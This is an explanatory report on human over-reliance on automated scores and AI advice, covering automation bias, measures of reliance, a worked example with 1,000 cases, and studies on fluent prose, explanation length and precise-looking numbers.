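# Why people over-rely on automated scores

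## What it means to rely too much on a score

A person relies too much on an automated score when they have the final say in a decision and follow a computer system's wrong output, despite having the means to notice the mistake. Psychologists and engineers have studied the problem since the 1990s, first among pilots and later in hospitals, the military, bail decisions and public administration.

In this report, a *score* is any number, category or recommendation that an automated system gives, but cannot impose, when a person must make a decision. For example, a loan officer gets a credit score with an application, a radiologist gets a scan with one region already marked, a claims handler gets a suggested payout, a recruiter gets a ranked list, and somebody with a rash gets a chatbot's opinion of what it is.

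Psychologists called this arrangement a judge–adviser system before it involved software. One person (the judge) makes the decision, and another (the adviser) gives opinions that the judge may use or ignore. Most experiments on automated advice make software the adviser and run in three steps: the participant answers alone, sees the system's output, and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used this order. The first answer lets researchers distinguish people who changed their minds from people who already agreed with the system. A loan officer who opens a file with the score at the top never gives that first answer. In the same review, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, so much of the evidence on reliance comes from people with no training in the task and little at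 stake.

### Deference, over-reliance and automation bias

*Deference* means adopting the system's output in place of one's own judgement. The term is neutral, because deferring is sensible when, for example, a system reads X-rays better than the first-year student using it. *Over-reliance* is deference to a wrong output that the person could have recognised as wrong with the knowledge and evidence at hand. *Under-reliance* is rejecting a correct output that the person had good reason to accept.

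Many researchers use a looser definition. In what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which 10 of their 22 experiments use, accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. This is easy to count, but it lumps careless mistakes together with mistakes that nobody in the person's position could have caught. Suppose an applicant forges her payslips so well that neither the credit model nor the loan officer detects it. If the officer approves the loan and she defaults, the traditional view counts the approval as over-reliance. It seems more useful to ask what the officer could have seen. But this stricter definition is harder to apply, because somebody has to establish what the available evidence would have supported. That is simple in a laboratory, where the researcher plants the contradicting evidence, but often hard in a bank or a hospital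 after the event.

Reliance is a behaviour, so it also differs from *trust*, which is an attitude. A person may distrust a system and still have to use it.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to use an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. The term describes how a person reaches a decision, whereas over-reliance describes the decision itself. It comes from aviation research by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago. They and their colleagues had pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have screens instead of the old dials, fly scenarios in which they could make two kinds of mistake.

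A *commission error* is following a wrong cue, as when an automated aid gives a bad instruction and the pilot carries it out without checking the instruments or despite what they show. An *omission error* is missing a problem that the system did not flag, as when a fault develops, the aid gives no alert, and the pilot does not notice. The lack of an alert is also an output, so when a fraud filter lets a transaction through unmarked, the clerk has in effect received a score of "no problem".

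The clearest numbers on both errors come from an experiment with 80 undergraduates, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so anyone who looked could catch the failure. The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

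Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, they got 83.03 right and the unaided students 71.85. On the other twelve, where it failed, they got about 5.6 right and the unaided students about 11.8. The aid therefore led to roughly eleven more correct responses when it worked and about six fewer when it failed. Taking it away would have made these students worse at the job, even though it led them to miss things that almost nobody misses unaided.

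That mixture also appears outside the laboratory cockpit. *Automation bias*, a review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) that focuses on healthcare, reports that most research finds better overall performance with decision support, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors it introduces. The review covered 74 papers and concluded that automation bias "appears to be a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields" (quoted in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*).

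People can rely too much on an automated aid even when they underestimate its reliability. The students in Skitka's study put their aid's reliability at about 81 per cent, when it was in fact 94 per cent, yet they still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. This makes it less likely that people over-rely on aids simply because they trust machines too much.

People sometimes follow automated advice even after opening enough reference information to see that it is wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes this as a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. The automated cue can replace weighing the evidence as well as searching for it. A log of the pages a doctor opened therefore does not prove that the doctor checked the advice.

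### How researchers measure reliance

The crudest measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of final decisions that match the system's output. It is also the easiest for an organisation to compute from its own records, because it doesn't require people to give a first answer before they see the output.

The *switch rate* is stricter. It counts only the cases in which the person's first judgement differed from the score, and is the share of those in which the person moved to the score. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses this formula. Other researchers, including Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues in *Under what influence* (2026), divide by all cases instead. If someone disagrees at first in 260 cases out of 1,000 and switches to the score in 130 of them, their switch rate is 50 per cent by the first method and 13 per cent by the second.

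A *negative consultation* occurs when a person changes a correct first judgement to a wrong one after seeing the system's output. This measure separates bad switches from good ones, which neither version does. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians dropped their own correct decision for the system's wrong one in 6 per cent of cases. A negative consultation can only occur when the person is right and the system is wrong. If such cases are rare, clinicians may have switched to the wrong answer in most of them.

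Two ratios avoid this problem by limiting which cases they count. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person corrected their answer, out of those where they were wrong at first and the system was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where they were right at first and the system was wrong. A perfect score is 1 on both. Raees and Papangelis found the first ratio in 10 of their 22 experiments and the second in nine.

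For estimates on a scale, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An insurance adjuster looks at a damaged car and guesses that the repair will cost £4,000. The system's estimate is £6,000, and she settles on £5,500. She has moved £1,500 of the £2,000 between her guess and the system's estimate, so the weight she gave its advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

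If the garage then sends a bill for £5,800, the advice greatly improved her estimate. If the bill is for £4,200, the advice increased her error from £200 to £1,300. The weight is 0.75 in both cases. The measure is also undefined when the first estimate and the advice are the same, and for yes-or-no decisions it can only be 0 or 1, so Campagner and colleagues consider it informative only for numerical decisions. Averages can also hide differences between people. A mean weight of 0.5 across a department could come from everyone moving halfway towards the system's figure, or from half the staff adopting it and the other half ignoring it.

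### A thousand cases

A worked example helps show what these measures can and cannot determine. Take 1,000 cases that call for a yes or a no, such as whether an insurance claim is fraudulent. The score is right in 900 of them, and a reviewer working alone is right in 800. Suppose the errors are independent, meaning the reviewer is equally likely to be wrong whether the score is right or wrong. The cases then fall into four groups, depending on whether the score and the reviewer are each right or wrong.

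| Reviewer's first judgement | Score | Cases | Right if the reviewer follows the score | Right if the reviewer keeps the first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 900 | 800 |

A reviewer gets 900 of the 1,000 cases right by always following the score and 800 by working alone. A reviewer who somehow picked the right answer every time the two differed would get 980 right. Choosing between the two answers can't fix the last 20 cases, because the reviewer's answer and the score's are wrong in the same way and there is no disagreement to reveal the mistake.

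The reviewer and the score disagree in 260 cases, and the score is right in 180 of them, or 69 per cent. A reviewer who knows only that there is a disagreement should therefore follow the score. Settling each disagreement by tossing a coin would produce 850 right answers in total, 50 fewer than always following the score.

This reviewer's judgement can improve on the system's 900 right answers only in the other 80 cases. Each override (a decision that departs from the system's output) gains a right answer if it falls among those 80 and loses one if it falls among the 180, so a reviewer who rescues 40 of the 80 and spoils 40 of the 180 still ends up with 900. To do better, she needs something that distinguishes the two groups, perhaps a letter in the file that the model never processed, and she needs to find it in the time she is allowed. In these 1,000 cases, the clinicians' 6 per cent would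 come to 60 negative consultations, equal to three quarters of the 80 right answers that review could have added.

An auditor who finds that staff agree with the score 92 per cent of the time has learned very little about whether they rely on it too much. The perfect selector would match the score in 920 cases, but so would a reviewer who overrode it 80 times, always when it was right, and finished with 820 correct decisions. Even a reviewer who never saw the score would match it in 740 cases, because both would be right in 720 and both wrong in 20.

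Clinicians can often agree with a system while rarely deferring to it. Campagner and colleagues pooled four medical studies with 330 practitioners and more than 15,000 decisions. Final decisions matched the system's advice 79 per cent of the time, yet participants changed their minds in only 8 per cent of cases. They mostly kept their correct answers when the advice was wrong, but when the advice was right they also kept their wrong answers more often than they corrected them. Under-reliance was the larger problem in the pooled data, though it ranged from extreme among 12 radiologists who read knee scans to absent among seven orthopaedists who read spinal X-rays. In all four studies, participants had to give a first answer before they saw the advice, which may well make people readier to defend that answer.

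How much a reviewer should follow the score depends on what the files contain. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines over-reliance as following the system in disagreements more often than a rational chooser would. This chooser sees the case, the person's first judgement and the system's output, and picks whichever of the two answers has the better expected result. If nothing in the 260 disputed files distinguishes the 80 where the reviewer is right from the 180 where the score is right, the rational chooser always follows the score. The best attainable result is then 900, and over-reliance is impossible by this definition. If the files contain enough information to settle every dispute, the chooser follows the score in 180 of the 260 and reaches 980.

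Guo and colleagues also separate how often a person follows the score from when they follow it. Suppose the files do settle every dispute and two reviewers each override the score 60 times. One overrides 50 of the 80 recoverable cases and 10 others, and ends with 940 right. The other overrides 15 recoverable cases and 45 others, and ends with 870. Sixty perfectly placed overrides would have given 960, so each reviewer loses 20 right answers by following the score slightly too often, overriding 60 times instead of 80. The first loses another 20 and the second another 90 by overriding the wrong cases, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss.

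The traditional view is hard to apply to the reviewer with 870. She did worse than the score alone, which suggests that she should have relied on it more, but she also accepted 65 wrong outputs that she could have rejected, which suggests that she should have relied on it less. Guo and colleagues point to the same contradiction in published experiments. Instructing her to rely more or less on the score would help little, since her main difficulty is telling one sort of disagreement from the other.

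Assuming independent errors overstates how much human review can help, probably by quite a lot, because cases that are hard for software are often hard for people too. If the reviewer and the score were wrong together in 50 cases instead of 20, with the same 900 and 800 correct overall, there would be only 50 recoverable cases, and perfect selection would yield 950 correct decisions.

### What counts as a cause of over-reliance

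A confident tone, a tight deadline or a general preference for algorithms over human advice might make people follow a system more often, but that does not by itself mean they over-rely on it. If a reviewer used to keep every first judgement, and some feature of the display makes her give way in a random tenth of the 260 disagreements, she gains 18 right answers and loses 8 on average. The feature therefore reduces her mistakes by 10, though it would look harmful to anyone who counted only the 8 losses.

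A proposed cause of over-reliance must therefore raise the share of wrong outputs that people accept by more than it raises the share of right outputs they accept. If both shares rise by the same amount, people are deferring more, and whether that is good depends on whether the system is better than they are. If the share of wrong outputs accepted rises more, people have become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

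Counts still matter because they determine how many answers the reviewer gets right overall. If a feature raised acceptance by 20 points among the 80 wrong outputs and by 5 points among the 180 right ones, she would lose 16 correct answers and gain 9. If the increases were 10 points and 5 points, she would lose 8 and gain 9, so she would be worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones even though her total rose by one. (If a missed fraud does far more harm than a needless investigation, the total is the wrong measure anyway.) But counts depend on how often the system errs, which experimenters usually set themselves, so the rates are a better guide to what might happen elsewhere.

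To apply the standard, an experiment needs both right and wrong outputs, and a comparison group without the suspected cause. Inexperience is a convenient example of such a cause. In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants judged images before and after they saw a system's feedback. Overall, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the system was right and fell by 4.8 where it was wrong. Students gained about as much from correct feedback (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from incorrect feedback (9.6 points).

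A study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with a simulated system supports the same conclusion. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), experience made little difference when the system's suggestion was right: inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of the images correctly and very experienced readers 82.3 per cent. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8 per cent correctly and very experienced readers 45.5 per cent. Inexperience therefore seems a plausible cause of over-reliance, although researchers can't randomly assign people to be inexperienced, and inexperienced readers would presumably have got more of the difficult images wrong even without a suggestion.

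## Clear and fluent language

Many automated systems now give their output in full sentences. A chatbot writes clear paragraphs about a rash, and a claims system adds a written summary to its suggested payout. One proposed cause of over-reliance is that people find such text easy to read and mistake that ease for a sign of accuracy.

*Processing fluency* is psychologists' term for how easy a stimulus feels to process (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010, *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*). Its sources include the contrast between letters and background, the readability of handwriting and fonts, the clarity of a recording, and the familiarity of a speaker's accent (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021, *Metacognitive experiences as information*). Repetition and rhyme also make a sentence easier to process. People notice the ease but seem unable to tell where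 it came from.

Fluency is how easy a text feels to read, which is separate from its accuracy, the confidence it expresses and the quality of its argument. "I have no idea what this rash is" is easy to read but expresses no confidence, while "The annular morphology of the plaque renders tinea corporis indubitable" is hard to read but expresses complete confidence. Either sentence could be accurate, and neither gives much of an argument. Chatbot answers tend to be clear, confident and full of reasons all at once, so it is hard to tell which of these qualities persuaded the reader.

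The case against fluent language has four steps:

1. Clear text is easier to process.
2. People take ease as a sign of truth or competence.
3. In machine-written text, ease is a poor guide to accuracy.
4. People therefore accept more wrong answers.

The first step is nearly true by definition, and current systems do write text that people find easy to read. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts and found the human-written one more readable only about 30 per cent of the time. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors gave AI-written scientific abstracts an average readability rating of 73.0 and human-written ones 67.9, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also made substantially fewer edits to the AI-written abstracts. They may have been complacent, but they may equally have judged correctly that the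 text needed less editing.

### Ease as a sign of truth

The best-known test of the second step, *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999), varied only the colour of the words. It showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The students judged the harder statements true about as often as chance, and the easier ones significantly more often than chance. Colour has no bearing on whether a statement is true, so legibility must have changed some of the answers. The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, compared with about half a standard deviation for repeating a statement.

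Repetition can make people believe a statement even when they once had good reason to reject it. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which participants heard statements from a male and a female speaker and learned that everything one of them said was false. Participants later judged that speaker's statements true more often than statements they had never heard.

Colour and repetition are very different from clear prose, however, and the evidence on wording is weaker. In one experiment that Reber and Unkelbach cite, people found "Birds of a feather flock together" more convincing than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". Zhang and Schwarz (2020) tested a subtler difference in wording. People process large numbers faster and more accurately after phrases like "more than", and small numbers after ones like "less than", because those are the usual combinations. People also judged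 claims with the usual combinations true more often, though Zhang and Schwarz caution that this may have another explanation.

In an experiment with 46 people, concrete wording ("The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson") seemed truer than abstract wording ("The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens"), with an effect of 0.48 standard deviations. (Both sentences are false, since Lessing wrote the play.) *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, 2019) repeated the experiment with about five times as many people, once in person and once online. The effect shrank to 0.08 and 0.11, and neither was clearly different from zero. Concreteness is not quite the same as ease, so this doesn't refute the second step, but it is a reason to be wary of small experiments where rephrasing has a large effect on belief.

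Most of these experiments also used trivia that participants could not check. When someone has no idea where Osorno is, even a faint feeling of ease may affect the answer. A loan officer has a file to read, and it is unclear how much that feeling matters when better evidence is available.

### Why the inference is often sensible

Believing what is easy to process sounds foolish, but Reber and Unkelbach argue that it usually pays. Their argument concerns statements that have become fluent because a person has met them before. Let *t* be the share of those statements that are true and *j* the share that the person judges true. If the person accepts true and false ones at the same rate, then:

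share of correct judgements = t × j + (1 − t) × (1 − j)

Students in one experiment accepted roughly 60 per cent of familiar statements. If a person does the same and 90 per cent of those statements are true, the person is right 58 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). The figure would be 60 per cent if every familiar statement were true and 40 per cent if none were. Leaning towards belief is more accurate than guessing as long as more than half of what people hear is true.

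This argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that true and false statements become fluent equally easily. If they do, fluency doesn't help anyone tell them apart. The person does better than chance only because most of the statements are true, and someone who believed all of them would be right 90 per cent of the time. Reber and Unkelbach give a reason to think that fluency is itself some evidence of truth. The Great Pyramid has one true height and countless false ones, so people should hear the true figure more often than any particular false one.

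Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that polished prose used to require education and editorial labour, so it was an imperfect sign that the writer was competent. If a surveyor's report is clear and well organised, it is reasonable to suspect that the survey was careful too.

People can also unlearn the link between ease and truth. Reber and Unkelbach describe a training exercise in which all the easy-to-read statements were false and all the hard-to-read ones were true. Afterwards, participants judged new statements true more often when they were hard to read. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) found this reversal harder to teach when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. Warnings help too. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, found that people who expected some claims to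 be false were less prone to believe repeated ones. People who use a chatbot that often makes well-written mistakes might therefore come to discount its style, but only if they discover the mistakes.

### When good prose costs nothing

A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can produce a polished wrong answer as easily as a polished right one. Zhang and colleagues argue that polish is therefore no longer a sign of reliability, because fabrications can now read as well as expert testimony. In their experiment with 81 participants, people who had no other indication of reliability rated fluent fabrications at 6.28 on average and fluent true texts at 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. This fits the third step and suggests that people could not tell true from false when everything read well. But the experiment had no badly written texts for comparison, so it doesn't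 show that people would have done any better with clumsy prose.

Even if the fourth step is correct and people accept more wrong answers, that alone is not over-reliance. If a system's right and wrong outputs read equally well, readers swayed by good prose will accept more of both. For the reviewer from the thousand cases, better writing lowers the total only if she accepts more extra wrong outputs than extra right ones.

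Fluent writing could make readers worse at telling sound summaries from faulty ones. They might be satisfied with the summary and never open the file, and so miss the letter that contradicts it. Fluent writing might also hide a warning they used to rely on. A manager looks twice at a muddled note from a junior colleague, but software that tidies up every note removes that warning and leaves any mistakes in the thinking uncorrected.

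### Longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge a model's answers from its prose. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now several generations old. Across the main experiments, 301 participants each saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice on academic subjects or short trivia, along with the model's answer and usually an explanation. They then estimated the probability that each answer was right.

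The researchers compared participants' confidence in the model's answers with the model's own confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which participants never saw. The model's confidence matched its accuracy much more closely than participants' confidence did. When participants misjudged the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated it. For GPT-3.5, participants' confidence was off by about 29 percentage points on average, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

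People were also poor at telling which answers were right. If one right answer and one wrong answer are picked at random, someone guessing will have more confidence in the right one half the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations had more confidence in the right one about 59 to 60 per cent of the time, while the models' own confidence was higher for the right one 75 to 78 per cent of the time. The models therefore contained some usable information about which answers were less reliable that their explanations did not convey.

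A second set of experiments varied the length of the explanation while keeping the model's answer the same. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident after short explanations than after the bare answer, and most confident after long ones. Yet long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with none. People had much less confidence in answers that began "I am not sure", so hedging may help reduce over-reliance.

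Fluency alone doesn't explain why longer explanations made readers more confident, because a 115-word explanation of momentum takes more effort to read than a nine-word answer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people treated length itself as a cue, much as a student might assume that a longer essay took more work. The long versions also contained reasons, which gave readers some excuse for being more confident, even if the reasons turned out not to help.

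Most of these participants also did not over-rely on the models in this report's strict sense. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. They mostly lacked the knowledge to catch its mistakes. They were too confident, but overriding the model more often would probably not have improved their answers.

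### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

People who don't know enough to correct a system can still decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to do so. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants each answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

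The researchers chose questions that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get wrong. This makes the results easier to interpret, because nobody can defend the participants by saying the advice was usually good. Several stronger models often got most of the questions right, though all of those the researchers checked failed on the hardest one.

In the first of the five experiments, participants in the AI group could ask the live model each question. In the second, third and fourth, anyone who asked for advice saw one of three answers that the model had given earlier. In the fifth, the advice appeared automatically beside every question. In the third, fourth and fifth, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

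| Experiment | Participants | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live model | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded answers | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: confidence ratings added | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: payment reminders added | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
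| | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: advice always shown | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People without AI declined to answer between 17 and 44 per cent of the time, and people with it hardly ever did. Among unpaid participants in experiment 3, those without AI declined 32 of every 100 questions, got 28 right and 40 wrong. Those with AI declined 2, got 11 right and 87 wrong. Of the 47 extra wrong answers, 30 correspond to questions that people would otherwise have declined and 17 to questions they would have got right. Those 17 look like over-reliance in the strict sense, but nobody gave an answer before seeing the advice, so the researchers could not observe anyone changing their mind.

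Participants also became much more confident with AI. In experiment 2, their average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it when there was no payment, and 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it when there was payment.

The payments helped a little. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline more often, and that AI would weaken this effect. Money had a modest effect on declining, clearest in experiment 3, and AI did not significantly change that effect. Paid participants asked for advice less often (in experiment 2, 4.93 times out of six, compared with 5.44 for unpaid participants) and got more answers right when AI was available. But paid participants with AI still declined far less often than people without AI.

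Given how confident they were, it was reasonable for the participants with AI to answer. With equal rewards and penalties, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50 per cent, and they put their chance at over 70 per cent, so their mistake was believing the advice. The participants without AI also answered too often. Their average confidence was well under 50 per cent, yet they declined only 21 per cent of the time in the paid version of experiment 2. At the average rates in that version, participants without AI would have lost about 8 cents over the six questions, and those with AI about 38 cents.

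### Was it the fluency?

These experiments show that people will adopt a wrong answer when they could have declined to answer. They do not show that fluent writing is the reason, because every participant with AI saw the same kind of fluent answer and every participant without it saw none. People may have adopted the answer because it gave them something to type, however it was written. To isolate the effect of fluency, the experiments would need a third group who saw the same wrong answer in clumsy prose, or just the word "green". If that group declined as rarely as the group who saw fluent answers, fluency would not explain the result.

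Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge several possible explanations. People may trust the AI, having an answer available may make it feel easier to commit to one, or fluency may prevent the doubt that would otherwise make someone pause. The effect of the payments is weak evidence against fluency as the only explanation. *Attenuating Truth Effect and Moses Illusion* reports that monetary incentives did not reduce the tendency to believe repeated statements, which is the strongest known fluency effect. If the film answers had worked the same way, 10 cents a question should have made little difference to how often people followed them. The comparison is rough, however, because the paid participants could also avoid the advice by not asking for it.

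The experiments also included almost no correct advice, so they cannot distinguish over-reliance from a general readiness to defer. Marcoccia and colleagues say it remains untested whether people stop declining to the same degree when the advice is usually correct.

Only some of the studies varied fluency directly. Reber and Schwarz varied colour, while the rhyming experiment and Zhang and Schwarz varied wording, but all three measured belief in isolated statements. Steyvers and colleagues varied length, but longer text also adds content. Zhang, Huang and colleagues inferred a role for fluency without varying it, as did Marcoccia and colleagues.

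More recent experiments vary the presentation of machine-written text, though they measure people's impressions more than their mistakes. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), participants imagined writing with AI tools that displayed text at different speeds and in different styles, and researchers studied how this affected their perceptions of the text. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) compared original scientific texts with versions that AI systems had successively rewritten about a hundred times. Readers found the rewritten versions more credible, whether the original was hedged or assertive. But the rewriting made hedged language more assertive, so readers may have responded to the text's confidence rather than its fluency. The increase in credibility did not fully carry over to what people said they would do.

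Another reason to doubt that fluency has much effect on people who use these systems every day is that they are used to it. Reber and Unkelbach report that the effect on belief is especially strong when a statement is surprisingly easy to process, as when it follows a run of harder ones. A claims handler who reads forty well-written summaries a day has no reason to find the next one surprisingly easy. If the effect depends on contrast, it should be strongest in people who are new to the system or who see its output beside badly written human notes.

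Psychologists once hoped that making text harder to read would make people think more carefully. In a well-known experiment that seemed to support this, people solved more counterintuitive maths problems when the questions were in a hard-to-read font. Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found that the font had no effect on how many problems people solved. This doesn't undermine Reber and Schwarz's result, because they measured belief, not effort. But it weakens the idea that easy text makes people think less carefully, and that version of the fluency argument would best explain why a loan officer with the right evidence in the file never looks at it.

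## Exact-looking numbers

Many scores appear as numbers with no accompanying text. An insurer's screen might show a 72.5 per cent chance that a claim is fraudulent. People may take the exact digits as a sign of careful measurement, and so believe the figure more readily than they would believe "about 70 per cent".

*Precision* is how finely a number is stated, and *accuracy* is how close it is to the truth. If a garage quotes £4,312.60 for a repair and then bills £6,000, the quote was precise but inaccurate. "About six thousand" would have been accurate but imprecise. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of cases that turn out right. It applies to a set of predictions, because a single claim is either fraudulent or not. The insurer's system is calibrated at 72.5 per cent if about 725 of every 1,000 claims given that figure are fraudulent.

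Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If 5 per cent of all claims are fraudulent, a system that gives every claim a 5 per cent chance of fraud is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone find the fraud.

### What the decimal place hides

Suppose the insurer's system finds 40 past claims that resemble the new one, and 29 of them were fraudulent. Dividing 29 by 40 gives 0.725, so the screen shows 72.5 per cent. But another 40 equally similar claims would probably have given a somewhat different figure. The usual approximation for a 95 per cent interval, which is roughly the range of underlying rates that fit the sample reasonably well, is:

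0.725 ± 1.96 × √(0.725 × 0.275 / 40) = 0.725 ± 0.138

The interval runs from about 59 to 86 per cent. With 40 claims, the figure can only move in steps of 2.5 points, so one fewer fraud would have made it 70.0 and one more would have made it 75.0. The decimal place wrongly suggests that the system can distinguish 72.5 from 72.4. The system would need about 31,000 similar claims to narrow the interval to half a point either side, which would justify a whole-number percentage, and about three million to justify the decimal place.

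Even the interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample. It is reliable only if the 40 claims resemble the new one in the ways that matter, investigators classified them correctly, and fraudsters haven't changed their methods since.

Suppose the insurer investigates every claim that scores 70 per cent or more. This claim scores 72.5 per cent because 29 of the 40 claims in the sample were frauds, so it goes to the investigators. If two of those 29 had been honest, the score would have been 67.5 per cent and the insurer would have paid. If the underlying rate were really 65 per cent, a sample of 40 would still reach the cut-off about three times in ten. A claims handler who sees only the label "high risk" can't tell this claim from one that scores 98 per cent. The cut-off may still be sensible, since the insurer has to draw a line somewhere and 72.5 per cent is its best estimate.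 But a handler who finds a receipt that explains the claim has much more reason to override the label than they could tell from the label alone.

Hiding the exact probability can also improve decisions. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) had 150 loan specialists decide on applications. Some saw an AI system's raw probability, and others saw only whether it was above or below a cut-off of 30, 50 or 70 per cent. Those with the 50 per cent cut-off were right 4 percentage points more often than those with the raw probability. However, the specialists had no useful information that the system lacked, so their best policy was to follow it. The less detailed signal probably helped because it made them do so more consistently. The result is therefore weak evidence about a handler who does have extra information, such as a receipt in the file.

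### Why precise figures sound knowledgeable

A speaker who chooses a fine unit implies that she knows the answer to about that level of precision. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, base this on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners assume that speakers try to be truthful and informative without claiming more than they know. In their example, nobody worries when a friend who said she would arrive in two hours takes two and a half, but if she said 115 minutes and is half an hour late, people start to wonder what happened.

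In one experiment, 90 students read that a construction project would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks", then circled the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. The gap between the two dates averaged 140 days for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks". In another experiment, 84 people imagined renting a GPS device for a 90-minute hike. When the cheaper device's battery was described as lasting "up to 120 minutes", 57 per cent chose it over a longer-lasting one, compared with 26 per cent when the description was "up to 2 hours".

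The effect disappeared when people had reason to doubt the source. Zhang and Schwarz told 128 people that a new car would go on sale in "2 years" or "104 weeks", and asked how long any delay might last. When the date came from the company's chief research officer, people told "2 years" expected a delay of 17.6 months, and people told "104 weeks" expected 9.6 months. When the date was a rumour from a fan website, the wording made no reliable difference. Nor did the wording matter when the source was a power company with a record of falsifying its financial reports.

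Precision also affects whom people choose as advisers. In *Show Me the Numbers* (2014), Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer asked volunteers to judge how confident other people had been in their answers to geography questions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, volunteers thought people were more confident if their answers had more digits, such as "20.85 miles" instead of "21 miles". In the second experiment, described in InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 163 paid participants played a price-guessing game. They saw suggestions from an audience, some round ($60) and some not ($63), and then chose audience members to advise them in later rounds. They preferred the ones who had given precise figures.

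Preferring precise advisers is reasonable if they know more, and among people they often do. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and that precision carried information beyond people's stated confidence. In software, however, a developer usually fixes the number of decimal places in advance, so the screen shows the same number of digits whether the system drew on 40 past claims or 400,000.

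### When a computer gives the number

If Grice's account is right, people should stop reading anything into precision once they realise nobody chose it. *The power of precise numbers* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2013) tested this by asking 112 people to estimate what shops pay for a DVD drive that sells for $29.75 or $30. When a retailer gave the selling price, people's estimates averaged $4.70 below the precise price and $8.20 below the round one. When a computer program had supposedly averaged the prices at three shops, the gaps were $8.10 for the precise price and $7.60 for the round one, and the difference was not reliable.

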